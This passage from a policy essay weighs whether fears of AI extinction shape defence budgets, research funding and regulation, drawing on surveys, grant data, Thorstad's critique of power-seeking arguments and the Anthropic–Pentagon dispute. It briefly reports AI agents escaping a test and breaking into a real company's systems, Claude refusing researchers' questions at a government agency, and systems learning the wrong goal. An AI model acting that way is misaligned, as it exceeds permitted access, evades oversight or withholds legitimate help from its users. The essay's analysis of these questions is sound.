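The $53.6 billion depended on a $350 billion package that Republicans could have passed with a simple majority in the Senate. The package had not advanced by mid-November, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*, citing Breaking Defense. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill* reported that Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defence spending subcommittee, had said in the summer that it was safe to conclude there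 would be no such bill. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would keep pushing for the money, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January. A temporary funding law kept the government open until 11 December.

The appropriators' stated objections were about budgeting, not killer robots. House members called the separate package "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that the Pentagon should use its annual budget to pay for weapons it buys every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes a similar case for steady funding and notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous package almost a year after it became law.

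Senator Joni Ernst did raise the question of control at the May hearing, asking whether Directive 3000.09, which sets the rules on autonomous weapons, could keep pace with the group's growth. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and the fighting in Iran.

### Machines, China or the battlefield?

Fear of machines explains the $16.85 billion for drones and $14.4 billion for defences against them less well than it explains the other spending. A government worried about superintelligence would start by funding the inspection and control of advanced models, and one that wanted to build superintelligence before anyone else would start with computing power.

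Fear of China is a better explanation because it has been present from the start. The group absorbed Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023 as an answer to China. The programme was supposed to field thousands of unmanned systems within two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). But Replicator never had consistent funding, so alarm about China was not enough to produce tens of billions of dollars. The administration also doesn't always act as if it were in a desperate race. At the May hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked why it was letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Michael answered that selling older chips might keep China dependent on American technology. That policy is coherent, but it is odd for a government that believes a few months' lead could decide everything.

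The officials who defended the request talked mostly about recent wars. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", according to the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*. The budget overview also cites lessons from recent conflicts and singles out one-way attack drones. Ukraine is the obvious source of those lessons. They can't have come from the 2026 war with Iran, because Hurst told reporters that the Pentagon drew up the budget before that war began, as Scripps News' *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict* reported.

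Battlefield experience is therefore probably the best explanation for why the money was for drones. It doesn't explain the amount, since drones were already killing large numbers of soldiers in Ukraine when Replicator was struggling to get funding. The amount grew after the administration decided to seek $350 billion outside the normal budget and needed things to spend it on. Hurst described the mandatory money as a way to give certain items a one-time increase.

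Another item in the same package, $46 billion for government-owned AI computing, is the better candidate for spending on an AI race. The department says it would build "enduring strategic advantage", and classed all of the money as purchases and operations, with none for research. If warnings about superintelligence have helped win funding for a race, they most likely did so here, but the department's main argument is that its offices waste money by buying AI chips separately.

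## Does fear of extinction take money from other AI harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract people from the damage AI already does. In June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Bareis and colleagues describe critics who go further and say that the debate uses up intellectual, regulatory and material resources. These critics would rather use those resources to address problems such as the power of the largest technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

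Extinction stories might distract from other AI harms in three ways. They might make the public care less about bias, misinformation and job loss, take up ministers' and legislators' time, or divert research money. Any of these could be true without the others, and only the effect on public concern has been properly tested.

### Do extinction headlines make people care less about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They ran the first on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology. Nobody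 could take part twice.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in how sensational or partisan they were.

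Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated, from 1 to 5, how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked, on scales from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all of these questions.

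The extinction headlines frightened people, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The last column is the p-value, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

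| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
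| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The one decrease, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is consistent with a fall of 0.2 points but not of 0.4. But it had no British participants, so the headlines may still have distracted the British half of the second sample.

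In the third experiment, all the groups, including the one that had just read about extinction, considered AI more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two dangers about equally. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

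A rating scale is a poor guide to budgets, though, because a participant can give every danger a nine out of ten, while a minister has limited time and a funder with a fixed budget has to take money from one subject to give it to another. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, while officials have heard the warnings for years, often directly from experts and company heads. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

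### Does it take up officials' attention?

The evidence about officials is mixed. At the Bletchley summit, which Rishi Sunak's government hosted in 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt mainly with extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. But President Biden's executive order, signed the same week, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models. Critics cited by Bareis and colleagues think the vetoed Californian safety bill steered American debate towards speculative threats. That claim is hard to check without knowing what legislators would otherwise have debated.

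Companies have narrowed the meaning of AI safety more clearly than governments have. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examines the frameworks in which leading developers list the dangers that would make them restrict a model. Most have triggers for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. Silva argues that these frameworks determine which tests engineers build, and that the tests then influence which research can get funding. A narrow idea of safety could plausibly reach public funders this way. But fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation, because British ministers removed bias from UK AISI's remit in 2025 while also dropping the word "safety".

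A better test would count hearings, speeches and staff by topic before and after the spring of 2023. It would have to count totals as well as shares, because alarm can put AI on the agenda of people who had ignored it. If a legislature went from 10 AI hearings a year to 40, and the share about bias fell from half to a quarter, the number of hearings on bias would still double, from five to ten. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, claims that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another, but it relies on Hoes and Gilardi, who did not study officials.

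### What a test of crowding out needs

No published study appears to have compared government AI grants by topic before and after 2023. The closest is *Trust Issues*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation's analysts searched for grants from the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), randomly sampled 100 from each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, and sorted them by title and abstract. They estimated that about 6 per cent of the AI money went to making systems robust or safe, 2 per cent to fairness and 2 per cent to interpretability. Privacy research grew from under 1 per cent to at least 5 per cent, but the analysts could not determine why.

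Fiscal 2022 ended two months before ChatGPT appeared, so the study covers only the period before the alarm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed federal AI grants up to May 2023, the month of the extinction statement. Neither data set covers enough of the period after the alarm began to test whether it drew money away from work on other AI harms.

Extending the federation's sample by a few years wouldn't be enough to detect a fall in fairness funding. When 2 per cent of the money goes to fairness, a sample of 100 grants, many of them not about AI, will contain one or two fairness projects. To detect a fall from 2 per cent of grants to 1 per cent, a researcher would need about 2,300 AI grants from each period. The federation's search found only about 1,000 grants a year, including the irrelevant ones, so the researcher would have to classify nearly every AI grant for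 several years.

The test would also need a fixed budget, because one topic can gain without another losing if the total grows. The NSF began a programme on fairness in AI in 2019, and *AI Needs to Learn How to Play Fair* reports that it gave 13 teams $9.5 million in 2022. The foundation launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 and awarded $10.9 million for it. These dates don't show that safety replaced fairness, because Amazon co-funded the fairness programme and Open Philanthropy the safety one, and there is no reason to think that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given its share to fairness. Even within a fixed budget, money for safety need not come from fairness. It could come from the 85 to 90 per cent of the AI money that, by the federation's estimate, went mainly to making systems more capable or applying them to other problems.

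The second requirement is a comparison funder that faces the same politics and fashions but has less reason to respond to warnings about extinction. The grant cancellations of April 2025 show why one is needed. The NSF cancelled more than 400 grants worth about $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). FYI, a science policy news service, later reported that a union had listed more than 1,000 cancellations in a single week. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others who wanted to help people detect deepfakes.

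Critics want governments to study these present harms, and the money for that research did disappear. The foundation's director wrote that projects whose impact was limited to "subgroups of people based on protected class or characteristics" did not serve its priorities, according to the science magazine Eos. That stated reason had nothing to do with extinction, so anyone who simply compared 2022 with 2025 would be wrong to blame the cut on fear of superintelligence.

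A comparison funder allows a researcher to subtract such causes. Let $F$ be the share of the AI budget that goes to fairness at the funder that heard the warnings, and $C$ the same share at the comparison funder:

$$\text{effect of the warnings} = (F_{\text{after}}-F_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

If fairness research's share fell from 10 to 6 per cent at the first funder and from 10 to 7 per cent at the second, the warnings would explain one percentage point of the first funder's fall, and politics or fashion would explain the other three. The National Institutes of Health might serve as the second funder, since it pays for research on bias in medical AI, has little to do with superintelligence, and faced the same administration. The comparison would be imperfect, because medicine has its own fashions.

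Finally, the researcher has to apply the same topic labels throughout. NSF says one of its safety projects, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois, will both "prevent bias and discrimination" and align AI systems with human values. Someone who files it only under safety will record a drop in fairness funding that didn't happen. Applicants also have a reason to remove words like "bias" from their abstracts now that the government has cancelled grants that used them.

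### What conference papers suggest

Silva's main study comes closer to a before-and-after comparison, but it counts papers instead of money. It uses language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, but their number rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences grew quickly.

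Ethics research almost quadrupled, so it is hard to call this crowding out. The critics can point out that the share of ethics papers at the seven conferences on machine learning and language had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. They can also argue that ethics research would have grown faster without the competition, but these data can't test that. Companies also pay for much of this research, so even a clear shift in papers would be weak evidence about government grants.

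Almost three-quarters of the safety papers were on interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Fear of extinction may have brought researchers into the field, but few of them published on the scenarios that frighten people most.

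### What would count as distortion?

Crowding out is an improvement if it moves research money from a danger that was getting too much to one that was getting too little. Fear distorts research spending when it leads a funder to choose a different mix of topics than it would after weighing how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, how far research could reduce it, and who else is paying for the work.

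Nobody has done this weighing in full for AI, so both sides quote surveys of experts. These seem to contradict each other.

| What researchers asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "What worries you most about AI?" (2024) | 3,718 AI researchers | 3.4 per cent named existential risk |
| How probable is it that human-level AI turns out extremely badly, for example in human extinction? (2016, 2022 and 2023) | AI researchers, 2,778 of them in the 2023 survey | Median of 5 per cent |
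| Which technical research would most reduce severe harm? (2024–25) | 53 specialists | Forecasts of new abilities and tests for dangerous ones near the top |
| How likely is each of 24 risks to cause a catastrophe within five years? (2025) | 272 experts | Above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 |

The question about the greatest worry comes from a University College London (UCL) survey. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam presents the survey as a correction to the headlines. She and her colleagues sorted the answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9, misinformation with 8.8 and jobs with 7.1. One respondent wrote that they worried not about a rogue AI like Skynet but about how people use much more stupid systems for their own benefit.

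In the same table, bias got only 4.5 per cent of answers, barely more than existential risk, and environmental harm got 1.3 per cent. Another 4.0 per cent were about alignment and control, the subject of most research on extinction risk. If budgets were set by the share of researchers who named each danger, fairness and alignment would get about the same amount.

The probabilities come from AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. Hoes and Gilardi note that people often cite its 5 per cent median. This figure doesn't conflict with the UCL result, because the same person could give both answers. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity and a 90 per cent chance of flooding elections with lies may well name misinformation as her greatest worry, and still have good reason to want protection against extinction.

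The wording of the question also affects the answers. An open question records whatever comes to mind first, so it misses dangers that people take seriously but don't think about every day. A question that asks how likely extinction is introduces the idea, and someone who has never thought about it may choose 5 per cent because it sounds suitably small. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports large framing effects in such surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the estimates implied an even chance by 2047. When it asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the estimates implied an even chance only by 2116. The questions differ, but few people would expect the answers to be 69 years apart.

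The UCL team also collected its answers in the summer of 2024, when models did not yet reason at length before answering, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out. Some respondents may have changed their minds since.

It is more useful for a funder to ask what research would achieve. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey ranked areas by the product of their two average scores. Monitoring AI agents, for example, scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for progress, and its product of 19.7 ranked fourth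 among the areas that enough people had rated. Tests for deception and for knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons scored slightly higher.

This ranking supports much of what UK AISI does, but it can't show that the institute is right to leave out bias, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded governance and research on AI's social effects. Only 53 of the 515 people they invited took part, and they told respondents to rate areas they knew, so specialists mostly judged their own subjects. The highest-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect score for importance from three respondents.

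*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts present and future harms on one scale. Even assuming that governments and companies take practical precautions, the 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent for each of five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. These results give little support for funding work on only one kind of danger. But the study counts any loss of more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, as a catastrophe. A bad recession and the end of humanity both pass that threshold, so a funder can't decide how to divide its money from these probabilities alone.

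### Is the argument strong enough for the attention it gets?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different case for distortion in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He cites Sunak's summit, more than $600 million in donations to the Future of Life Institute and the Californian bill, and says such unprecedented concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. He thinks one of the two main arguments for it, that AI systems will seek power over people, is not strong enough.

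Thorstad objects to inferring what an AI system will do from what would be useful to it. Power would help a system achieve almost any goal. Money would likewise help Thorstad achieve most of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, one has to show that many systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

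The usual evidence comes from systems that learned the wrong goal. One learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple and language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to test treatments if told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

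Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which counts possible preferences. In a simplified version, an AI system can reach three different outcomes if it keeps running and only one if it shuts down. If every ranking of the four outcomes counts equally, shutdown comes first in only a quarter of them, so "most" preferences favour staying on. Thorstad suggests replacing the shutdown state with 27 harmless states that the system can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. By the same method, 27 out of 30 rankings now favour one of these states. If counting preferences predicted what a trained system will want, engineers could easily make AI safe by adding such states. He thinks it reveals little about this, because training doesn't choose preferences at random.

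This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, and Thorstad doesn't claim that it does. Supporters of the research can reply that governments routinely prepare for unlikely disasters if the damage would be great enough. *Big bang, low bar* takes its title from this principle. If the £27 million in UK AISI's Alignment Project reduced the chance of losing all 8 billion people by one in 100 million, it would save 80 lives on average, at about £340,000 each. British transport planners value preventing one death at around £2 million, so the project would easily be worth the money.

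But if the reduction were one in 100 billion, the cost would be about £340 million per life, and road safety would be a far better use of the money. Nobody can measure which figure is closer. Arguments like the one Thorstad criticizes are a large part of the case for the higher figure, so his criticism still matters when the stakes are high. He also compares the argument with the amount of "policy interest", and governments have shown much more interest than money. Justifying a summit and several speeches may have required a stronger argument than justifying a testing centre with $10 million a year.

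Recent systems have also weakened part of his case. A chatbot's answer to a question about tumours is limited evidence of what an agent will do during a long task, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into a real company's systems. In Thorstad's analogy, the agents robbed the bank, but they did not try to take over the world. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that AI systems will cross serious limits to get something useful than that they will disempower humanity.

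Some research is worth funding whichever danger is greater. A method that reveals why a model reached its answer could expose a plan to deceive its developers or a pattern of rejecting loan applicants from one neighbourhood. If such research were common, competition for funding between the two kinds of harm would matter much less. Silva's figures suggest that researchers seldom connect the two. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and only eight papers mention race.

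Safety measures can even add to the harm that critics complain about. Silva lists findings that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, can disadvantage people who speak African American English. A funder could address this at little cost by requiring in its solicitations that anyone who builds such a filter test it on the speech of the people it is most likely to misjudge.

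## Who gains and who loses when fear justifies research?

People who think governments pay too much attention to human extinction often attribute that attention to those who benefit from it. They suspect AI companies of talking about distant dangers to escape regulation, and wealthy donors of buying influence over officials. Companies and donors have interests at stake, but that doesn't prove they are scheming, and caution has sometimes cost them money.

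### The tobacco comparison

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the charge against companies on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful, and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a different way to avoid regulation, by drawing attention to harms that haven't happened yet.

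Kayser-Bril's main evidence comes from 2023, when European legislators were negotiating the AI Act and politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. Executives including Elon Musk called for a pause in AI development, but none of them paused. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of losing control of civilisation made present harms look small and suggested that only the companies could manage their own creations. In September Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the act.

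Kayser-Bril's account combines a sequence of events with a guess about motive. He cites no internal document, and he thinks executives more likely noticed the story's power than agreed on a plan. A charity, the Future of Life Institute, wrote the letter asking for the pause. Kayser-Bril says that American government documents from 2016 left societal collapse off their lists of AI risks, but the White House did discuss superintelligence that year and decided that it should have little effect on policy. The final AI Act put extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which is odd if the strategy was meant to protect them.

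The charge is more plausible when it concerns research. A company can easily welcome a government laboratory that studies future systems, because the laboratory may test the company's models for free and gives ministers something to show voters who want rules. Calls for more research would then help AI companies delay regulation, as they helped tobacco companies. Some people who fear extinction have suspected something similar. In 2023 Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company, complained that close ties with AI developers had made part of his own field "very subservient" to them.

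If the warnings are only a tactic, companies should stop being cautious when caution costs them money.

### What Anthropic's refusal cost

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good test because a court has published much of the record. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on its Claude models and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

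On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its affiliates, or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security and force the company to supply it without restrictions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to provide AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets alone. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems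 more reliable, but that it had not accepted.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of "defective altruism", a pun on effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members fear extinction from AI.

Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with AlgorithmWatch's account, because a company known for warning about the future was limiting how a customer could use a product it already sold. The dispute shows that Anthropic would risk money for caution. It is much weaker evidence that the company's warnings about extinction are sincere, because Amodei did not base his case for the limits on extinction.

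The contract itself was a small loss. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and $11.56 billion of that came in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, when the company refused. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue.

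The threat put far more than Anthropic's $200 million contract at risk. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* names Amazon, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would have had to cut their ties. Amodei had heard the threat two days before he refused. Anthropic later claimed to have lost billions of dollars in business. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate, not a sum that a court has awarded.

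Critics can reply that a reputation for caution is good marketing. Anthropic's revenue rose again to almost $17 billion in the third quarter, and in November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale ever. These figures don't prove the critics right, because customers may have admired the refusal or simply wanted a model that writes good code, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned without the ban.

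Both sides can quote Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warns of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute and says that customers may delay purchases. The prospectus also says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that it presents Anthropic as the company best placed to deal with those risks, as AlgorithmWatch would expect. A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, because listing a danger helps protect a company if shareholders sue. Anthropic also discloses that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which is better evidence because delaying puts a company at a disadvantage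 against its competitors.

### Who gained from the dispute

Anthropic's rivals took over the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that he shared Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI then signed a contract that allows "all lawful purposes". Reason reports that the contract rules out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, and military users were trying models from OpenAI and xAI. A claim about what "the industry" wants can't cover both Anthropic and the companies that profited from its refusal.

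The Pentagon's supporters also have a reasonable argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who writes for a think tank close to Trump, says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it. Officers need to know that a tool will work during an operation.

Judges have disagreed about why the government acted. On 27 August the Californian court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority connected the exclusion only to the company's refusal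 of a contract term, not to its advocacy of AI safety. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, reports that the decision was 2–1 and that Anthropic has petitioned the full court to rehear the case.

The two courts read the same events differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. This appears to be the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the California court also considered. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

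Both sides also relied on the claim that nobody can fully predict what these models will do. Amodei used it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. In Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and suggested that this justified treating it as a risk. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Thayer's side used the company's statements about the dangers of advanced AI against it in court. A company that warns about its own products can therefore expect opponents to quote the warnings. If both sides are right about unpredictability, the obvious thing to fund is reliability research, which Amodei had offered to do with the Pentagon.

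### What donors paid for

Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the National Science Foundation's safety programme, gets much of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2023 and 2024, journalists found that grants from Open Philanthropy and other donors close to effective altruism had gone to people who were advising governments on AI.

| Who received the money | Connection with government | Money reported |
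|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Partner of the British taskforce | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Alignment Research Center | Its model-testing project was another partner | $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $4.5 million from two other funds |
| David Krueger, Cambridge | Joined the taskforce as a researcher | $1 million from Open Philanthropy |
| RAND, a research organisation | Advised on President Biden's executive order | $25 million from Open Philanthropy |

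After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the Alignment Research Center promised to return $1.25 million that FTX had given it. Three of the four partner organisations the taskforce announced in September 2023 had received money from such donors.

Some of the money put people inside government offices. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Before the Bletchley summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank with a similar donor, was arranging to lend its head of AI policy to the science ministry one day a week.

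The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, from March 2024, reports that RAND "heavily shaped" the executive order and that the US AI Safety Institute was about to hire Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at about 50 per cent. The article includes no reply from RAND or Open Philanthropy. It also says the "doomers" believe that AI will become conscious, although the argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't require this.

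### Funding, shared belief and control

A grant recipient may have shared the donor's views before receiving any money. Jason Matheny, later RAND's chief executive, published his paper on human extinction in 2007, years before Open Philanthropy existed. The foundation's money can't have given him the idea, though it could help RAND hire people to work on it.

Officials who share a movement's beliefs can direct public money to its causes without any donation from the movement. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, the chair of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, told an effective altruism conference that the agency's new directors would have "a pretty good overlap" with some of the movement's main causes. The agency later committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, roughly three times the largest grant in the table. A government spokesman said Clifford was not part of the core movement.

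Control is a stronger claim because it means that a donor could make officials do something they otherwise would not have done. A grant condition or a decision that officials reversed after a donor objected would be evidence of control, but the reporting from 2023 and 2024 contains neither. The executive order also has a broad scope, which would be surprising if a foundation worried about extinction had dictated it.

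Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Michael Levine, responded to the critics in 2023 by saying that people inspired by effective altruism had been warning about AI since before the current companies existed. He added that many of the foundation's grantees supported strong regulation despite the industry's objections. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that donors were working for the companies, but people in the movement had also invested heavily in Anthropic. Those investors stood to gain if warnings made AI look more valuable, and to lose if the warnings led to strict rules.

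The British government denied that effective altruism was steering its policy. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who belongs to the movement, pointed out that think tanks had petitioned ministers about such risks for years. "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he said. If he is right, ChatGPT's arrival changed ministers' minds more than any improvement in the lobbying did.

A foundation can still have great influence without controlling anyone. Suppose ten groups know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and one foundation funds eight of them. An official who picks a group at random will pick a grantee four times out of five, and that group will tend to ask the questions its donor considers important. Governments exposed themselves to this influence by funding so little of the work before 2023. UK AISI can now train evaluators with public money, which should gradually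 reduce its dependence on donors' choices.

### Did the Terminator scare researchers away?

In 2014, a journalist tried to interview roboticists about a machine takeover. Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse* reports that four prominent figures declined. A fifth person, who would not be named, said people in the field feared for their credibility and thought others had already explained the topic well enough.

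Four refusals are weak evidence that experts generally keep quiet, and the second reason sounds more like boredom than fear. But most of the people who spoke on the record were not robotics researchers. They included a law professor, a trade newsletter publisher, the head of an industry group, and a physicist who thought machines might try to turn humans into cyborgs. If experts keep quiet because the subject sounds silly, the public hears about it from people who know less.

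In August 2015 IPWatchdog's *Far-flung fears of AI weaponry and superintelligence come from big names* described a growing concern that misunderstandings in the media could lead to cuts in AI research funding, though it named nobody who held this view. AI researchers had lost funding before, notably in Britain after a critical government-commissioned report in 1973. But that report complained that AI had achieved too little, and the cuts were not motivated by fear of powerful machines.

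The same article gave Musk's $10 million as an example of alarm also bringing money in. Many teams applied for it, so researchers who wouldn't discuss the Terminator with a reporter may have been willing to take money to make AI safer. The White House then responded to the debate with a research plan instead of the feared cuts.

The image of a robot apocalypse may have mainly made it harder to fund work that was openly about superintelligence. Something like this happened in nanotechnology, which grew while Congress dropped the study of Eric Drexler's molecular machines. The 2016 White House plan likewise left out research on machines that don't resist being switched off. Neither case proves that embarrassment was the cause. Rejected proposals and reviewers' comments would be better evidence, but funders usually keep them confidential.

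### "Robustness", "assurance" and "security"

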